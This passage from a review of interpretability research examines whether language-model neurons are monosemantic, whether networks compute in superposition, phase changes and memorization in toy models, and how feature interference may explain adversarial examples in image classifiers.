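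Some of the 2026 studies focus on what activates a neuron and others on what the neuron contributes, so their percentages measure different things.

### How many jobs a neuron has

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

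The 90% figure depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single meaning. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater might count as several meanings. Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations are considered.

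He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training, each related to an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to somebody who saw only the trained network.

Superposition and recursive generalization could each give a neuron several meanings, so the disagreement is partly about why those meanings share a neuron. If superposition is the cause, the combination is arbitrary and researchers can learn almost nothing from it. Under recursive generalization, the meanings are linked and researchers can follow the links. However, someone determined to find a link can find one between almost any two concepts after the fact. Watching neurons during training, as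 Cammarata did, is a better test than inspecting the trained network, because it shows whether each new meaning grew out of an earlier one.

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. It is sparse if it has few components, and faithful if those components account for the behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. *Literature Review*, a blog post about the paper, attributes this result to the use of individual neurons' activations instead of the whole layer's output, and to RelP, a method for estimating each neuron's contribution. Using activations matters because the layer's output is a vector in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special meaning.

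Researchers who trace circuits this way do not need to train an autoencoder, and they avoid the errors in its reconstructions. But a sparse circuit does not require monosemantic neurons. Each behaviour could involve few neurons even if each neuron took part in many unrelated behaviours.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, addressed that gap. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range.

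Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really do have several meanings.

AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions in three tests:

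- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the estimates for the real values undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

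The 73% result is the most informative because it ties the description to the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% figure comes from an easier test, since a rough description is often enough to tell a relevant passage from a random one.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied the outputs of neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

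In the 2022 experiment where a small network computed absolute values, a neuron that served two features wrote to both features' outputs whenever it was active. If language models shared neurons in this way, Shone and Dunlap should have found unrelated concepts together much more often than the 1% they reported.

The neurons also proved useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

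### Objections

Cammarata's essay drew strong support and strong criticism. *Media Monitor* includes three critical replies from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and left open how much combinations of neurons matter, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports.

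The November papers, which came after these replies, address part of Potts's complaint by measuring what the essay had estimated. They do little to address Hilton's, because a model can have readable neurons and still have far too many for anyone to understand how they work together.

The choice of texts is another weakness. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that interpretability is supposed to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. It proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

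*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

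| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore involve more than 250,000 neurons, though the higher count does not make any single neuron harder to interpret.

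inneratom-ai also questioned how typical a mixture-of-experts model is. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The neurons in experts also look selective partly because the model has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the same tokens into groups. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used. Its test also doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has, though the group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

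### Whether networks compute in superposition

Even if every neuron had only one meaning, the residual stream would still need superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all. They all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 neurons per dimension. Some neurons have similar outputs, but unless nearly all of them do, their output vectors must represent more concepts than there are dimensions.

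Linsefors (2026) makes the same distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer near its full capacity, but not in its feed-forward neurons. Two of her reasons are that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

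She also doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. The absolute-value network corrected some of them by using one neuron to cancel interference from another, but a neuron used this way has less capacity for other work.

Her remaining reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a language model's parameters into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the feed-forward layers, whereas a network computing in superposition should have more. This argument depends on VPD's accuracy, since the method would give the same result if it missed many subcomponents or merged them.

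One objection to Linsefors's view is that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a model could do this without superposition in the neurons, by using different combinations of the same neurons for different facts. The "John" neuron helps with at least two unrelated facts, and each fact also involves other neurons.

Superposition in the residual stream still affects computation, because it creates connections that serve no purpose. Suppose one neuron writes the vector w and a later neuron reads the residual stream with weights g. The strength of their direct connection is g·w, called a virtual weight. With so many vectors in so few dimensions, most pairs overlap slightly, so even unrelated neurons are connected. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a virtual weight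 an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In 2025, Anthropic studied these weights in a toy model that, like the 2022 network, projects features into fewer dimensions and back. The virtual weights between features are therefore the entries of WᵀW. In the pentagon from 2022, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, about 0.31 to two of the others and about −0.81 to the other two. Only the 1s help rebuild the input. If someone could delete a 0.31 without changing anything else, the loss would fall, because one feature would no longer cause false activity in another. Deleting a 1 would raise the loss sharply. In the 2025 model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit.

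Nobody knows the intended circuit in a real model. Anthropic had found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together over millions of tokens, and suspected that these weights were interference. To study such weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on language and split it into virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each weight by how much it changes the model's output and whether that change helps.

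Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each one contributes to several features depending on context. Three months later, Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, found little sign of this in a much larger model. Size could explain the difference, since a tiny model has fewer neurons to divide among its features. But Cammarata could interpret the neurons of even the smallest image classifiers he trained.

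## Phase changes, memorization and adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues also used superposition to explain adversarial examples and abrupt changes in what a network stores. In January 2023, Anthropic researchers also connected superposition to networks that memorize their training data.

### Replications of the phase diagram

The basic toy-model results are well replicated. Besides Redwood Research and Tom McGrath, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the main plots "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute and Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, reproduced others.

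The activation function affects the phase diagram, which Redwood took as a sign that some activation functions encourage more polysemantic neurons than others. The boundaries in the original diagram therefore depend partly on the ReLU.

McGrath found smooth changes in the best weights, which explain why the original plot looks blurry near the point where its three regions meet. McGrath's solution, which added the blended or "confused feature" phase, also showed that the loss has two minima in some settings, and training may be more likely to reach the worse one. McGrath suggested that larger toy networks might jump between such minima during training.

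### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues had seen jumps of this kind. In one run, all the features ended up in antipodal pairs, but along the way the dimensionality of some features jumped from one value to another, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, which led them to suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps.

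Chen and colleagues gave the jumps a firmer theoretical basis using Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights after n training examples. Most of the probability lies near the solution with the lowest free energy, which, leaving out constants, is

F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. With six features and two hidden dimensions, a pentagon that ignores one feature has L = 0.0687 and λ = 7. A hexagon has L = 0.0482 and λ = 8.5, because it fixes three more parameters, each of which adds 0.5 to λ.

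With 100 examples, the hexagon's lower loss counts for about 2.1 in its favor and its extra complexity counts for about 6.9 against it, so the pentagon is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the lower loss counts for about 205 and the complexity for only 13.8, so the hexagon is more probable. The more probable solution changes somewhere between these two sample sizes.

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training, though not Bayesian, passes through the same polygons. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated complexity rose at each step. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies every such step.

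There is also evidence that smooth loss curves hide jumps in language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) suggested this for BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tested the idea by grouping training examples whose losses changed in similar ways. On arithmetic and English text, some groups showed distinct breakthroughs that the average loss had concealed.

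Other changes are abrupt enough to see directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on a grammar test. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the model's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%, and its internal activations changed markedly. OLMo-1B, a model of similar size, changed in several stages.

These studies support the guess about loss curves, but they did not measure how features share dimensions. A model could acquire grammar suddenly without any feature moving from one geometric arrangement to another. Apparently, no one has observed a phase change in superposition itself in a full-scale model.

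### The mixture-of-experts prediction

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. A dense network computes every neuron for every input, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature mostly wastes computation, and sharing it among features is more efficient. A mixture-of-experts model can skip neurons dedicated to German when it processes French text, so dedicated neurons waste less computation.

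*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy models. It compared a dense network with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions to networks that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. A router sent each input to about a quarter or a fifth of the experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards about one as the number of experts rose.

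The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. With the same total number of parameters, the mixture-of-experts networks had less superposition but higher loss, although they used fewer of those parameters on each input.

Chaudhari and colleagues also recomputed the phase diagram. Dense networks showed the same sharp boundaries as in Toy Models of Superposition, but with two or more experts the transitions were mostly gradual. Elhage and colleagues had taken the sharp boundaries as a sign that every network might have a regime free of superposition. That argument is weaker for networks with multiple experts, even if they have less superposition.

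In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested a related prediction about neurons in real language models. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained classifiers limited to between one and 64 neurons. If a classifier needs only one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely.

Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. A mixture-of-experts model with about one billion active parameters also had this advantage over a dense model from the same family with seven billion. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar advantage with the same kind of classifier.

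But Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, and picked the best expert for each concept, so the router had done some of the sorting before any neuron was measured. This is the concern inneratom-ai raised about selective neurons in experts. The test also does not measure overlap between feature directions, so the prediction about superposition itself has direct support only from toy models.

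### Memorized examples as features

A language model that can recite a passage could have a neuron dedicated to recognizing it, but storing memorized passages in superposition would take fewer neurons. It would also cause little interference, because a model rarely encounters two memorized passages at once. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) explored this idea by training the toy model on limited data instead of the fresh random inputs used in the 2022 experiments.

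Their inputs had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so a typical example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1. Most of their networks had only two hidden dimensions, which let them plot both the feature directions and the hidden vectors of the training examples.

With few examples, the feature directions were disordered, but the hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing whole examples in superposition. Henighan and colleagues extended the measure of dimensionality to examples, and each of T examples on such a polygon has a dimensionality of 2/T. With many examples, the hidden vectors were disordered and the feature directions were regular. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network barely represented the other 9,995.

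Between these regimes, the loss on new examples rose before it fell again. This pattern, called double descent, is surprising because more data should reduce overfitting. The rise appeared in averages over four random datasets and in networks with more hidden dimensions.

Hobbhahn replicated most of these findings with a tenth as many features and lower sparsity. He still found double descent after changing the loss function or adding a ReLU between the layers, and concluded that it should be common. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same regimes, but his networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. Their test loss peaked as high as 5,000, while the original peak was about 1.01. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the differences.

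Jermyn also found that networks with two hidden dimensions started to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, regardless of sparsity. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not affect this. When one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example and four ordinary features instead of five ordinary features.

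The networks trained on intermediate amounts of data remained a puzzle because they seemed to store neither examples nor features cleanly. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that this was largely because training had failed to find the best solution. After trying a range of learning rates, its researchers found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond roughly 1,000 examples, the networks could no longer memorize each one exactly because too many examples shared features, so the best networks stored clusters of similar examples instead. At about 500,000, the best solution switched abruptly to storing features.

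In the January result, many of the networks that had learned features would have fitted their training data better by memorizing it, so the point at which they switched depended partly on how hard the memorizing solution was to find. Anthropic expected failures to find the better-fitting solution to be less common in realistic models, which have many more hidden dimensions.

All these experiments used toy networks. Henighan and colleagues said the most obvious open question was whether their account of overfitting applies to real models, and neither the replications nor the July update addressed it. A test in a language model would need a way to distinguish a direction that represents one memorized passage from one that represents a very rare feature.

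### How interference could cause adversarial examples

In the toy model without superposition, the output for a feature depends only on that feature's input. With superposition, the output also depends slightly on every other feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's direction. An attacker can therefore make small changes to many of those other features, chosen so that their interference adds up. Interference rarely adds up this way on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once.

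The size of the effect follows from the feature's dimensionality D. If the feature's direction has length 1, the output's ReLU is active, and the attacker's changes have a total length of δ, then the largest possible change in the output is δ/√D, because the feature's row in WᵀW has length 1/√D. That length is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, about 1.41 for one in an antipodal pair, and about 1.58 for one in a regular pentagon.

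Elhage and colleagues tested this by allowing changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to extend the result to real networks, but they listed what it would predict:

- Making a network robust to attack should reduce its performance, because it has to represent fewer features.
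- Robust networks should be easier to interpret.
- An attack designed for one network should often work on another, if correlations in the data lead both to arrange their features similarly.

The first two predictions match patterns that researchers had already reported by 2019, so they are weaker evidence than a new finding would be.

### Tests in toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the toy experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. With the original kind of attack, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. With a more standard attack, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

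Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect through adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs. Elhage and colleagues had found that this reduces superposition, but that removing it entirely took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis used attacks of 10% and also found fewer features per dimension. Average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

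Nobody can count the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly in ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for robust versions of the network than for ordinary ones, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last layer from 126 to 351, while a weaker one raised it only to 128. But reconstruction error can also depend on other properties of the activations, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

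*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports more mixed results. It uses an autoencoder's activations to estimate how many dimensions a layer would need to store its features without interference, and counts any excess over the layer's real size as superposition. By this measure, adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the network's size, but when the task was easy, the network could respond by adding features. This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition.

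In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, then used the feature directions to calculate the most effective attack. The attacks that a standard search found were close to the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

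They also tested the prediction that attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some features came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. This is the strongest support for any of the 2022 predictions about attacks, though it comes from toy networks.

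Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The models had a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that makes such a model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions and compared the predictions with the actual changes.

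| Dimensions per class in the narrow layer | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Interference predicts the side effects well when there are fewer dimensions than classes, but much less well when there is a dimension for every class. The narrow layer is artificial, but strong weight decay had a similar effect without one. As weight decay reduced the number of dimensions a CIFAR-10 classifier effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The amount of interference in an ordinary classifier may therefore depend on how it was trained.

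### The rival account

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks trained for accuracy learn to use patterns in the data that help predict the right answer but that tiny changes to an image can alter. The main evidence for these "non-robust features" is an experiment in which they altered images to fool one network and labelled them with the wrong answers it gave. A new network trained on these mislabelled images could still classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

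Gorton and Lewis explain this result through superposition, arguing that an attack activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with its target, so a network trained on attacked images can still learn something useful. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment to test it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is robust depends on how the network stores it. The same feature could be robust if its direction were at right angles to the directions that determine the answer, and fragile if it overlapped with them.

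The data in the toy experiments contain no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, but the networks were still vulnerable. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the vulnerability disappeared when the network had room for every class. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, though Stevinson and colleagues say it is not a necessary cause. Photographs may well contain fragile patterns, so a real classifier could be vulnerable for both reasons. To find out how much superposition contributes, researchers would have to reduce it in a real classifier without changing the training data, then measure how much harder the classifier became to fool.
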